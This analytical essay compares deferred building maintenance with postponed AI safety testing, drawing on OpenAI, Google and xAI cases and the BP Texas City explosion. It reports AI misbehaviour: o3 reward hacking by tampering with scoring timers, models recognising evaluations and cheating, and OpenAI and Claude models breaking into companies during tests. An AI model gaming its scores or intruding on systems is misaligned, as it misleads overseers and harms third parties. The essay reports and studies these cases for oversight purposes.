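# Deferred maintenance as an analogy for postponed AI safety work

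## What deferred maintenance and safety debt mean

Deferred maintenance is maintenance or repair that was due or scheduled but that the owner of a building, bridge or machine put off. The undone work forms a backlog, which owners measure in tasks, hours or money. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports a backlog of $370 billion for federal buildings in fiscal year 2024.

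Safety debt is a newer term than deferred maintenance, and it describes something in artificial intelligence that may work in a similar way. A company that trains a general-purpose AI model has to test it, guard it against misuse, protect it from theft, and try to understand why it behaves as it does. If the company releases the model with some of this safety work undone, it gains time but takes on a shortfall that somebody will have to deal with later. Researchers who call this shortfall a debt borrowed the word from software engineers, who had borrowed it from finance. Facilities managers and public accountants developed their own terms separately, and they have argued for decades about what to count as deferred maintenance.

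### When work counts as deferred

The Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board writes the accounting rules for US federal agencies. In *Statement of Federal Financial Accounting Standards 42* (2012), it defines deferred maintenance and repairs as work that an agency should have done, or had scheduled, but delayed to a future period. Maintenance here means work that keeps a fixed asset in acceptable condition, such as preventive upkeep and replacing worn parts. The definition excludes work that expands an asset's capacity or upgrades it for needs different from, or much greater than, its present use.

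Management decides what condition is "acceptable", and an agency may hold two identical assets to different standards if, for instance, one of them is in a harsher environment. The size of a backlog therefore depends on the owner's standard, and an owner could shrink the backlog by lowering that standard without repairing anything. The Board provides modest protection against this by saying that agencies should apply their standards consistently and explain significant changes.

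Postponed maintenance counts as deferred whether or not the owner had the money to do it. Some agencies had read an earlier rule as covering only the work for which they had no funds. The Board corrected them, explaining that a job still counts if the money exists but competing demands push the work into a later period.

Maintenance is deferred only if it was due and not done. A roof with ten good years left will eventually need replacing, but nobody has deferred that work. APPA's *Deferred Capital Renewal and Deferred Maintenance*, a guide from an association of facilities managers in education, describes how reported backlogs grew sharply when assessors began including the future cost of replacing building systems at the end of their lives. The totals now mixed past neglect with forecasts. Counting all the safety research that AI might one day need as safety debt makes the same mistake.

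Even owners who accept the federal definition disagree about when work becomes deferred. The Department of the Interior's *Guidance on Deferred Maintenance, Current Replacement Value and Facility Condition Index* (2006) gives the example of a generator whose bearings are due for replacement every three years. If the start date on the work order passes and nobody has done the job, the job is deferred. An inspector can also identify deferred maintenance later from physical evidence, such as missing shingles with rotten sheathing under them, which show that the roof has needed repair for some time. Jefferson Lab, a US Energy Department laboratory, uses nearly the same definition, but its *Guidance for Categorizing Deferred Maintenance, Repair Needs, and Modernization* (2022) does not count a missed preventive job as deferred maintenance, because missing it does not in itself make the equipment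 deficient. Jefferson Lab counts only a defect that results from the omission, so the generator with overdue bearings would already be in Interior's backlog but might never enter Jefferson Lab's.

### The facility condition index

Facilities managers divide a building's maintenance backlog by its current replacement value, because the backlog in dollars is hard to interpret without knowing the building's size. The replacement value is what it would cost to rebuild the building at its present size and function under current codes. They call the result the facility condition index. A building with a $5 million backlog and a $50 million replacement value has an index of 0.10. A higher index means worse condition.

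The National Research Council's *Key Performance Indicators for Federal Facilities Portfolios* (2005) found that this was the most widely used indicator among the agencies it studied, though they calculated it differently. The Energy Department and the Coast Guard divided backlog by replacement value. NASA scored its facilities from 1 to 5, with 5 the best, so its scale ran in the opposite direction. Agencies also kept lists of projects that had gone without funding for a year, and removed each project when it was funded, which could be well before work began.

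The index compares the price of repairs with the value of the asset, so it can be low even when postponing a repair is dangerous. The Department of the Interior gives the example of a $2 million elevator replacement in an asset worth $100 million. The index is 0.02, and a manager who does not run the building might call that acceptable and refuse the money, although a critical system has failed. Interior therefore lets such a failure justify spending regardless of the index, and reads the index alongside a separate score for how much the asset matters to the department's mission.

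It is hard to say what the denominator would be for an AI model. One could divide the cost of the missing safety work by the cost of retraining the model, but that cost has little to do with the harm the model could cause.

### From technical debt to safety debt

The debt metaphor began as a defence of working quickly. In *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, Cunningham (1992) described how a small team at Wyatt Software built a program for managers of short-term securities by growing it from a working prototype and rewriting sections as they came to understand them. Shipping first-time code, he wrote, "is like going into debt". A little debt speeds development if the programmers repay it promptly with a rewrite. Otherwise, they pay interest with every minute they spend on code that is not quite right, and the load can eventually bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill.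 He likened the traditional alternative, planning a program in full before writing any of it, to paying up front.

Cunningham had in mind code that worked and that the customer could be entirely happy with. The programmers who had taken on the debt were the ones who suffered from it. The passage does not discuss accidents or third parties, which is the largest gap later writers had to address when they applied the metaphor to safety.

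Others soon extended the idea. *Managing Technical Debt*, an article in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, applied it beyond first-time code and said that some reasons for taking on debt are good. The software writer Martin Fowler sorted debts by whether the team took them on deliberately or inadvertently, and whether doing so was prudent or reckless. A Carnegie Mellon textbook chapter, *Technical Debt*, applies his scheme to a company that makes delivery robots. Its engineers may copy each new obstacle-detection model onto the robots by hand, knowing that they will have to automate the process eventually. This debt is deliberate, and with competitors close behind, it may also be prudent. A team that has never heard of automating the process takes on the same debt inadvertently. The chapter's example of reckless debt is skipping the safety tests on the robot's perception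 models.

According to the same chapter, some safety debt is harder to clear than others. A company that launched without monitoring can add it later, but a company that has already ordered thousands of robots is in a much worse position if it then finds out that each one should have had a second set of sensors.

David Sculley and other engineers at Google brought the metaphor to machine learning in a 2015 paper on hidden technical debt. An earlier version of the paper had compared machine learning to a high-interest credit card. They argued that a machine learning system needs all the upkeep of ordinary software and has further problems of its own. The system depends on data that other people produce and may change. Several models may feed into one another, which makes it hard for engineers to tell which of them caused a fault. Such a system can fail even if nobody has changed its code.

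*On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 studies and sorts 31 types of AI technical debt into seven classes by root cause, such as data, software libraries, documentation and testing. It links these debts to six safety hazards and twelve security vulnerabilities, and collects 34 guidelines for preventing or reducing them.

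The term "safety debt" predates the current discussion of frontier AI, the most capable general models. Jane Cleland-Huang and Michael Vierhauser used it in 2018 for safety-critical software developed in short, agile cycles, where the safety analysis can fall behind the features. In *Position: We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt* (2026), Wallich and Douglas defined it for frontier AI as the cost of closing the accumulated gaps between the safety approach an AI system has and the one it needs. They believe the debt is growing rapidly and propose that developers keep a register of it. Because this is a position paper, the rapid growth is still a thesis to test against cases rather than a measurement.

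What a system "needs" is as hard to define as what condition is "acceptable" in a building, but a workable definition can be based on safety claims. A safety claim is a statement, explicit or assumed, that must be true for a system's use to be acceptable, for example that the model will refuse to help with a certain weapon, or that a person checks every payment before it goes out. Safety debt is then the cost of closing the gaps between the safety measures a system has and those it needs for its safety claims to be true. Assumed claims matter as much as published ones, since otherwise a developer could avoid safety debt by publishing no claims.

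This definition is broader than the accounting standard, which excludes upgrades for greater needs. Jefferson Lab likewise does not class equipment as failed merely because codes or regulations have become stricter since its installation. Safety debt includes such cases. If a developer gives a model access to customers' bank accounts, safeguards that were sufficient for conversation may no longer be, so a gap opens even though nothing has worn out and nobody has missed a deadline. An accountant would class much of the work of closing such gaps as a capital improvement. Wallich and Douglas list four features that make safety debt harder to manage than technical debt: the safeguards needed change over time, some gaps may have no known fix, the harm falls largely on third parties, and adversaries, or AI systems themselves, may actively exploit a gap.

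### Principal, interest and exposure

Any safety debt involves three distinct quantities. The principal is the resources needed to close a gap when it opens. Interest is the rate at which that amount changes while the gap stays open. Exposure is the probability of harm while the gap is open, multiplied by the size of the harm.

Suppose a company sells pharmacies an AI assistant that answers questions about doses, and launches it without testing its answers in Spanish. Testing and correcting them at launch would have cost $40,000, which is the principal. Six months later, several pharmacy chains have built their own software around the assistant, and every correction has to work with all of it, so the same job costs $52,000. The interest has been $2,000 a month, or 5 percent of the principal. If there was also a 2 percent chance over those six months that a wrong answer would do $5 million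 worth of harm, the exposure was $100,000.

A company that looks only at its own budget sees an extra $12,000 and may reasonably think the delay was cheap, but most of the other harm fell on patients. Interest can also be negative. If a university publishes a good Spanish test set in the fourth month, the job might fall to $15,000. Waiting would then save the company money, but it would not help the patients who asked about their doses in the first three months.

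Not everyone uses these words in this way. Cunningham used "interest" to mean the daily drag of working with poor code, not a rise in the cost of fixing it. *Meeting the Trillion-Dollar Challenge*, a Volcker Alliance guide to state budgeting for infrastructure, reports that US states generally use the terms for overdue work interchangeably. Hawaii defines its backlog as the cost of catching up, including the additional cost of having waited, so its figure combines principal and interest. These figures usually leave out exposure, which also has no counterpart in an ordinary loan, where the borrower knows how much is due and when. This is a reason to be careful with the word "debt", because it draws attention to the repair bill, which may be the smaller part of what is at stake.

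### The safety work on an AI model

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. It trains and runs them on compute, the processing power it owns or rents. Safety tests also need compute, which the company could otherwise use to train models or serve paying customers.

Some safety work resembles inspection. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In red-teaming, testers try to make a system fail or cause harm so that they can find its weaknesses before somebody else does. The developer reports its tests and protections in a system card, which is roughly a condition report that an owner writes about its own building. A safeguard, which blocks or detects harmful use or behaviour, is closer to a physical part. One example is a classifier, a program that screens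 users' requests and stops the dangerous ones.

Interpretability research tries to read a model's internal workings instead of judging the model only by its output. It fits the comparison with deferred maintenance least well because researchers are still working out what their results mean, whereas an engineer who doubts a weld can X-ray it, using a method the whole trade accepts.

Much of this work is inspection, so the disagreement between Interior and Jefferson Lab matters for AI. Skipping an evaluation doesn't damage a model. Under Jefferson Lab's rule, a developer has no backlog until somebody finds a fault, so it could avoid one by not looking for faults. Interior's rule, which counts the missed job itself, suits safety better. If the claim that a model is safe rests on a test, skipping the test leaves a gap in the support for that claim, even if the model has no fault.

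### Work put off, work unnoticed and work unsolved

The word "debt" blurs the differences between work that a developer knowingly put off, work that nobody noticed was missing, and work that nobody yet knows how to do. These differences determine what anyone can do about a gap.

Knowingly postponed safety work fits both the accounting sense of deferred maintenance and the ordinary sense of debt. For example, a manager might cut the red-teaming in a launch plan from two weeks to three days. Somebody knows what the task is, roughly what it costs and when it was due, and it can be finished with enough time and money. Postponing work can also be sensible. Jefferson Lab lets small exhaust fans run until they break, provided that they are cheap and easy to replace and that their failure does no serious damage to anything else. A developer could defend leaving some faults in a low-stakes product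 on the same grounds, but not where the harm would be large or impossible to undo.

When nobody notices that work is needed, there is no decision to defend. If it never occurred to anyone at the pharmacy company to test in Spanish, the test is on no list and in no budget, and the company's recorded backlog is zero. The federal definition can still cover such work, since it includes work that should have been done as well as work that somebody scheduled, but only after an inspector finds the problem. The company needs people who look for missing work and know enough about good practice to recognise it, because more money for the backlog will not help with work that isn't in it.

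Wallich and Douglas count work as safety debt even when nobody has settled how to do it. Suppose that a safety claim requires proof that a model has no hidden aims. There is no generally accepted method for producing that proof, so nobody can schedule the work, and its cost, the principal of the debt, is unknown. A sceptic could object that counting such work inflates the total, much as forecasts once inflated universities' maintenance backlogs. This is a reasonable objection to any single figure for the debt, because an unknown cost cannot be added to a sum. It is less convincing as a reason to leave the gap out altogether. If using the system is acceptable only when the claim is true, the claim still needs support, however hard the science is. But it is misleading to say that the developer has deferred the proof, since it chose to release the model without one when it could have waited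 or limited what the model may do.

Gaps also move from one group to another. When researchers publish a method that works, a problem that nobody could solve becomes a task that developers can schedule, and it can soon be overdue. When an employee points out a missing test and the company launches without it, an oversight becomes a deferral. A developer's deliberate debt can therefore rise just because people have learned more.

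How well a maintenance backlog serves as a guide to safety debt depends on how far the two behave alike, which they may do in some respects but not others. The comparison involves what a developer saves by waiting, who carries the risk in the meantime, how the backlog grows when new work arrives faster than old work is finished, and whether delay makes the work more expensive or sometimes cheaper. It also involves what decays in a system that doesn't rust, who is in a position to see that decay, how neglected work leads to an accident, and how a developer catches up after deciding to do so.

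## What safety work AI developers have skipped, postponed or rushed

A building owner's standards or work orders usually establish when a repair was due. AI developers have no shared schedule for safety work, so their public promises mostly determine what was due and when. Several of the disputes below are about what a promise meant.

### What the companies had promised

At a White House meeting in July 2023, leading developers including OpenAI and Google promised to test new models for safety and to publish a report on each major release that surpassed the state of the art. Elon Musk's xAI did not publicly join them, but in May 2024 it was one of sixteen companies that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories said they would publicly report their models' capabilities and risk assessments, and disclose whether outside organisations had taken part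 in the testing.

They also agreed to publish safety policies. METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of them cover when the company will run its evaluations, typically during training and before and after deployment. The policies of xAI, Cohere and NVIDIA are not among the nine.

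A rule that requires testing before deployment does not set how long the testing must last, so a company can comply with six months of testing or a few days. This matters for most of the OpenAI cases, where the complaint is usually that testers worked too fast, and the company can correctly reply that the tests were done.

### One week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, gave OpenAI its first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a written procedure for testing whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping somebody make a biological weapon. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that members of the safety team felt pressured to speed through the procedure to meet a launch date OpenAI's leaders had chosen. According to the Post, testers compressed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had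 invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, confirmed that the evaluations had taken one week, a claim that would otherwise rest on three unnamed sources. He agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" but maintained that a week was enough to complete them. He also described preparations that the critics had left out. The team had done dry runs in the weeks before, had booked human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and had agreed with senior executives that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the tests found anything alarming.

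The fallback was a real precaution, and many owners of old bridges have nothing comparable. But it only helps with problems that the testers can find in a week. The representative also said he had warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal board that reviews the results, that it would have limited time to analyse them. The shortage of time therefore affected the review as well as the tests.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She added that OpenAI had initially held back some multimedia features to continue safety work on them. This is the opposite of deferring maintenance, because the company delayed the product instead of the work. OpenAI also committed to allowing more time for later launches, but that commitment did not include a second, longer review of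 GPT-4o.

Two former employees criticised OpenAI's safety work under their own names. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the risks of far more advanced systems, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a former research engineer, described a pattern of rushing safety work to meet shipping dates. Saunders had resigned in February, so his account is evidence about the company's habits, not the GPT-4o tests.

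### The Financial Times report of April 2025

Eleven months after GPT-4o launched, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time further. Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), attributes the report to eight people familiar with the matter, who said that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate new models. Testers had six months for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. One current tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. Many outlets repeated the story, but they were all summarising the Financial Times investigation, so their coverage isn't independent confirmation.

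The comparison with GPT-4 is striking but hard to interpret, because the number of days is a poor measure of how much testing took place. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are", as quoted by Outsource Accelerator. A program can send a model ten thousand dangerous questions overnight, but it is harder to automate the work of a virology expert, who has to think up new questions, read the answers and judge whether they would work in a laboratory. The sources said that testing had become less thorough as well as shorter.

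OpenAI had committed to testing fine-tuned versions of its models, but the Financial Times also reported that it had done so only for older and less capable ones. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on specialised data. Testers can fine-tune a model on biological material, for example, to see how dangerous it could become if someone else did the same. Without this step, a test may underestimate the model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* notes that the safety report for o3-mini, a newer model, includes a result showing that GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning, but no such result for any newer model.

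OpenAI answered that no standard requires fine-tuning, that it follows best practice and that it documents its methods openly. That addresses the charge that it broke an industry rule, but not the objection from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, that OpenAI had made a commitment and the public deserved to know if it was not following through. Of the cases in the record, this looks most like overdue maintenance. OpenAI had a method, had used it before and had said it would use it again, but it released newer models in the meantime.

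Former staff also objected to tests on "checkpoints", the intermediate versions of a model saved during training. If the company keeps training the model, the public gets a version that the testers never saw. OpenAI said that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, but nobody outside the company could easily check that. xAI has since shown one way to remove this doubt, by stating in its model card for Grok 4.5 (2026) that results come from the final deployed checkpoint unless otherwise noted.

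### Fifteen days for o3

OpenAI reports in its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini that outside testing by METR on earlier checkpoints of the two models "spanned 15 days". The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* says METR's evaluation lasted three weeks. The two figures agree if the 15 days were working days, but the system card does not specify.

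Two or three weeks is longer than the "days" in the Financial Times report. Different testers may have had different amounts of time, and o3 may not be typical. METR says that two months earlier it received a checkpoint of GPT-4.5 only a week before that model's release. The evidence does not show that outside testers got steadily less time.

In that time, METR found that o3 tried to earn a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task in roughly 1 percent of all task attempts, a behaviour known as reward hacking. In one task, which was to make a piece of code run faster, the model tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 experiments, for instance by altering the timer to record an implausibly short run. METR did not conclude that o3 posed a significant risk of catastrophe. It did warn, in OpenAI's summary, that outsiders can give only limited assurances if they test a model only after training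 has finished, and that they would learn more by testing during development. Allowing more days for testing after training would not remove that limit.

### Late and missing reports

The complaints against Google and xAI in 2025 were mainly about documents. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available free to anyone on 25 March 2025, without publishing any information about safety testing. The date comes from a timeline by PauseAI, a campaign group that opposed the release, but it agrees with press coverage. According to the same timeline, Google's head of product for Gemini explained on 3 April that there was no model card (the same kind of document as a system card) because the company considered the release "experimental". Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought Google had broken the promises it made at the White House and in Seoul.

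Google published a six-page card about three weeks after the release and a longer report in late June. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the short card "meager" and found its lateness and lack of detail worrisome. Google told Fortune that any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate".

The dispute continued into August, when 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind, the company's AI division, of a "breach of trust". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports Google DeepMind's reply that its models undergo rigorous safety checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute, and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. If so, Google tested the model on time but published the report late, like a building owner who completes an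 inspection on schedule but files the certificate late. The letter also asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model. This was sensible, because Google's defence depended on not counting an experimental release as the deployment that made the report due. A facilities manager could similarly shrink a reported maintenance backlog by relabelling a building in daily use as a trial.

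OpenAI went further with GPT-4.1 earlier that year and announced that it would not publish a safety report. It argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since OpenAI's reasoning models outperformed it on many benchmarks. The argument has some force, because the White House promise covered only models more powerful than the state of the art. Whether a report was overdue therefore depends on how GPT-4.1 compared with other models, and OpenAI made that comparison itself.

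xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card. The company did not answer when a reporter asked whether one existed or would appear, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, denied that the company had done no safety testing and said that it had run evaluations for dangerous capabilities. He gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the missing report "reckless" and asked which evaluations xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. Marks worked for a competitor, but the question was fair, and Hendrycks's statement could not answer it.

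xAI published the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), last updated on 20 August, about six weeks after launching the model. The card names biology as the area of highest concern. On a practical virology test where human experts score 22.1 percent, Grok 4 scored 60 percent through the developer interface and 71 percent on the web. In a test that pressures models to lie, it contradicted its own beliefs in 43 percent of cases. The card also describes filters that block requests for help with biological and chemical weapons.

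The Grok 4 model card gives no dates for the tests or the filters, so outsiders still cannot tell from it whether the filters were in place at the July launch. If they were, the public was missing only a document. If xAI added them in August, people had six weeks of access to a model with expert-level knowledge of virology and without one of the protections that xAI itself thought necessary. Some safety work certainly followed the launch. xAI said that it had changed the model's instructions after finding that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, would search for what Musk had said on the topic.

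xAI's reporting has since become more regular. By April 2026 it was publishing cards that cover malicious use, loss of control and dangerous capabilities. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) also discloses a limit of the tests. Grok 4.20 can run as a single agent or as several working together, and xAI tested it as a single agent unless the card notes otherwise.

### A safeguard with a disputed due date

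In February 2026 safety experts accused OpenAI of leaving out a safeguard that its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, required for GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under the framework. A High rating requires several protections, including measures to catch a model that deceives its developers or works against their intentions when they use it heavily for internal research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI may have skipped these measures.

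OpenAI replied that the framework did not require the extra protections in this case, because they apply only when a high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines*, recounts the exchange and returns to it after the July breach of the AI company Hugging Face, when OpenAI models reportedly operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnson, the founder of the Midas Project, argued that those models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were.

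Maintenance works similarly, with some parts due on a fixed date and others only when a measurement shows wear. In the second case, an owner can avoid a backlog by not measuring, as under Jefferson Lab's rule. Critics say OpenAI skipped the safeguards, while OpenAI says they were not yet due. OpenAI may have read its policy correctly in February, but "has not demonstrated" is a weaker claim than "does not have", and how much weaker depends on how hard the company looked.

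### How much time outside testers get in 2026

Outside testers reported worse conditions in 2026. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published shortly after the Hugging Face breach, testers say they now have far less time before a release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the developer limits the number of requests, so they quickly reach the cap and cannot run large evaluations before the launch. Axios does not name the testers who described the shorter windows, or say how many there were or which developers they meant. Their account fits the week that METR had with GPT-4.5, but it does not show how much time testers get on average.

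Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, traced these problems to the fact that developers give outsiders access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with the companies they examine. A bridge inspector would be in a similar position if they needed the owner's invitation for every visit and might not be invited back.

Extra time would not solve everything, because many models now score so highly on routine cybersecurity tests that the results no longer distinguish between them. Amin Karbasi, the chief AI scientist at Cisco, said that if everyone scores 95 percent, companies may be training on the test. Lawrence Chan added that models increasingly cheat and recognise when someone is evaluating them. Harder tests are possible but expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said that a client had asked for a test that requires models to find and exploit serious,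 unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR considered whether a model might sabotage the company that built it. METR wrote that a convincing assessment might require much deeper collaboration with the developer than it had managed. This shortfall differs from a rushed test because METR finished what it set out to do, and no outsider could do the remaining work without more help from the company.

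Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, went further, concluding that testing before public release now comes too late. In his view, a capable model with harmful aims would already do damage during training or internal tests. If he is right, even a long testing period before launch would not cover those earlier stages.

### Safeguards on models inside the companies

Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the AI policy think tank GovAI, made a related charge to reporters in Washington on 29 September 2026. Chan said that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, *'We can't trust them completely'*, 2 October 2026). He thought that running models with their cybersecurity safeguards off and with too little red-teaming may have contributed to some of the year's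 incidents, but he did not name one.

Both researchers spoke under their own names and had just published a paper whose co-authors included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. They are well placed to know how the companies work. But the paper was about a future risk, and at the briefing they gave no figures for how often safeguards are missing.

The companies have confirmed part of the charge. OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic said its Claude models hacked three companies during testing while running without the monitoring and classifiers it uses on public versions. Both statements concern particular tests and do not show that either company leaves safeguards off in all its internal work.

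Testers also have a good reason to turn some safeguards off, because they learn little about whether a model can break into a network if the model refuses to try. xAI removes safeguards when it measures dangerous capabilities, according to its card for Grok 4, and seven of the twelve policies that METR compared include a plan to bring out a model's full abilities. An engineer who tests a pump to destruction also disables the automatic cut-off, but does so behind a blast wall. The missing refusals were part of the test design in these cases, so the serious question is what other barriers the companies had put between the model and the internet.

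Developers' written policies required fewer safeguards for models used inside the company than for models released outside it. OpenAI's framework requires robust safeguards before a High-risk model is deployed. During development, it requires appropriate security controls, and it requires full safeguards only once a model reaches the higher "Critical" level. A company can therefore run a High-risk model internally with its misuse safeguards off without missing any deadline in its own rules. Alan Chan's complaint is better understood as a criticism of the schedule. The gap can still count as safety debt, even if no policy set a date for closing it.

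### Overdue work and missing paperwork

The table sorts the cases by what happened to the work. Where the company and its critics disagree about whether any safety work was due, the last column shows what the answer depends on.

| Case | What happened | Done later? | Best evidence | Overdue task or paperwork? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Skipped** | | | | |
| Fine-tuned misuse tests on OpenAI's newer models, to April 2025 | OpenAI tested only older models this way | No results in the o3-mini report | Unnamed sources; OpenAI says no standard requires the tests | Overdue task |
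| Safety report for GPT-4.1, 2025 | OpenAI declined to publish one | No plan to publish | Company announcement | Paperwork, if GPT-4.1 was a frontier model |
| **Postponed** | | | | |
| Misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | OpenAI held that they were not yet required | Disputed | Named critics; OpenAI's reply | Overdue task, if the critics read the policy correctly |
| Safeguards on models used internally, 2026 | Companies ran some tests without the protections on public versions | Present on public versions | Company statements on particular tests; named researchers on the wider practice | Partly test design; overdue only where internal use needed the safeguard |
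| **Rushed** | | | | |
| GPT-4o evaluations, 2024 | One week of testing | More time promised for later launches | Confirmed by the company | Hurried inspection |
| OpenAI's newer models, 2025 | Days of testing for some staff and outside groups | Not established | Eight unnamed sources | Hurried inspection |
| Outside testing, 2026 | Days instead of weeks for some testers | Not established | Unnamed testers | Hurried inspection |
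| **Published late** | | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | No card at release | Card after three weeks, longer report in late June | Company documents; Google says it had tested the model | Paperwork |
| Grok 4, 2025 | No card at release | Card after about six weeks | Company document; a named adviser on the earlier tests | Paperwork, and possibly late filters |

The rushed tests do not fit the accounting definition of deferred maintenance well, because nobody moved them to a later period. They resemble a bridge inspection that needs a day but that an engineer finishes in an hour. The owner's records show no overdue inspection, but there is less evidence that the bridge is safe. Late reports are less serious if the testing behind them was sound. They are still a problem because outsiders cannot spot a weak test or a missing safeguard until they can read about it, and by then people are using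 the model.

OpenAI appears in most rows of the table, but this does not prove that it neglects more safety work than its competitors. It has published a detailed policy that critics can hold it to, and its current and former staff have talked to journalists. A developer that promised little and whose employees stayed silent would hardly appear in the table.

The record has this bias because journalists, former employees and watchdogs assembled most of it from outside the companies. No developer appears to publish a full list of its own overdue safety work. METR found nine elements that recur across the twelve companies' policies, from capability thresholds to oversight, and a list of unfinished work is not one of them. The US government can estimate, imperfectly, the overdue repairs to its buildings, but frontier AI has no public count of overdue safety tasks.

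## What postponing saves, and who carries the risk

Building maintenance is a large, regular expense, so an owner who postpones it saves real money. In 1990 a committee of the US National Research Council advised public agencies to budget 2 to 4 percent of their buildings' replacement value each year for routine maintenance and repair, and more wherever a backlog had built up. For a building that would cost $50 million to replace, that is $1 million to $2 million a year. This guideline is best treated as a rule of thumb. The National Academies later surveyed federal agencies and found that people had often quoted it but few agencies had adopted it, partly because it lacked statistical validation.

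Actual spending could be far lower. In the National Research Council's *Federal Facilities Beyond the 1990s* (1997), a Navy planner who arrived at the Pentagon in 1974 recalled that the Navy was then spending about 0.6 percent of the value of its shore bases on upkeep. At that rate, the $50 million building would get $300,000 a year, and its owner would save at least $700,000 compared with the guideline. The saving appears in this year's accounts, but the leaks and breakdowns come later, and someone else may have to pay for them.

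### The budget cuts at BP Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a 170-foot tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off, then exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), managers had known before the restart that a level transmitter, a sight glass and a pressure valve on the tower were faulty, but nobody had repaired them.

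The refinery's owners had been cutting its budget for more than a decade. Maintenance spending fell by 41 percent between 1992 and 1999, mostly under Amoco, which merged with BP in 1999. BP's chief executive then told the merged company's businesses to cut their cash costs by at least 25 percent. Texas City came close to the target within a year by cutting back on fire drills, training courses, inspection staff and plant maintenance. Its capital spending on safe operation and legal compliance fell by $33 million, or 45 percent, from 1998 to 1999. One BP refinery manager thought a 25 percent cut was unsafe after so many earlier cuts and refused to make it in full.

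BP's own internal analysis in 2002 concluded that the Texas City refinery's problems were "clearly linked" to a decade of lower maintenance spending, and a related study recommended spending $235 million more. That October, BP's head of refining told managers that the business was in financial "crisis mode". Maintenance spending rose by a third in 2003 and 2004, but much of the increase went on breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. An industry benchmark then showed that Texas City was spending more on maintenance than similar refineries, so its managers set a goal of cutting spending to close the gap. Because the benchmark compared spending, a neglected plant with many emergency repairs and a wasteful plant could look similar.

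BP could have afforded the repairs. The refinery made over $1 billion in profit in 2004, more than any other BP refinery. Late that year, BP's refining executives asked it to cut its budget by another 25 percent. The refinery's manager argued that the cut was too deep and got less than half of it reversed.

The bonus scheme also rewarded saving. Cost targets made up half of the bonus and safety a tenth, and the only safety measure was the injury rate, which includes falls and cuts but doesn't track thinning pipes. In 2003 BP stopped basing any of the bonus on whether tasks to prevent fires and explosions were completed. The completion rate fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004. A consultants' survey of the refinery's staff shortly before the explosion reported that managers found it more acceptable to avoid spending on keeping equipment in good condition, because the consequences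 might come later, "on someone else's watch".

BP disputed that the cuts had harmed safety. According to EHS Today's article *CSB*, BP spokesman Neil Chapman pointed out that the company's own accident report did not list budget decisions as root causes. BP's 2002 analysis makes it hard to accept that the cuts had not harmed the plant's condition, but that condition does not by itself explain the explosion. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) identified more direct links between cost-saving and the explosion. It found that cost had discouraged managers from replacing the vent system with a flare, which would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe. After the 1999 cuts, the refinery had also reduced the number of control-room operators for that area from two to one, and it later gave the remaining operator an additional unit to run.

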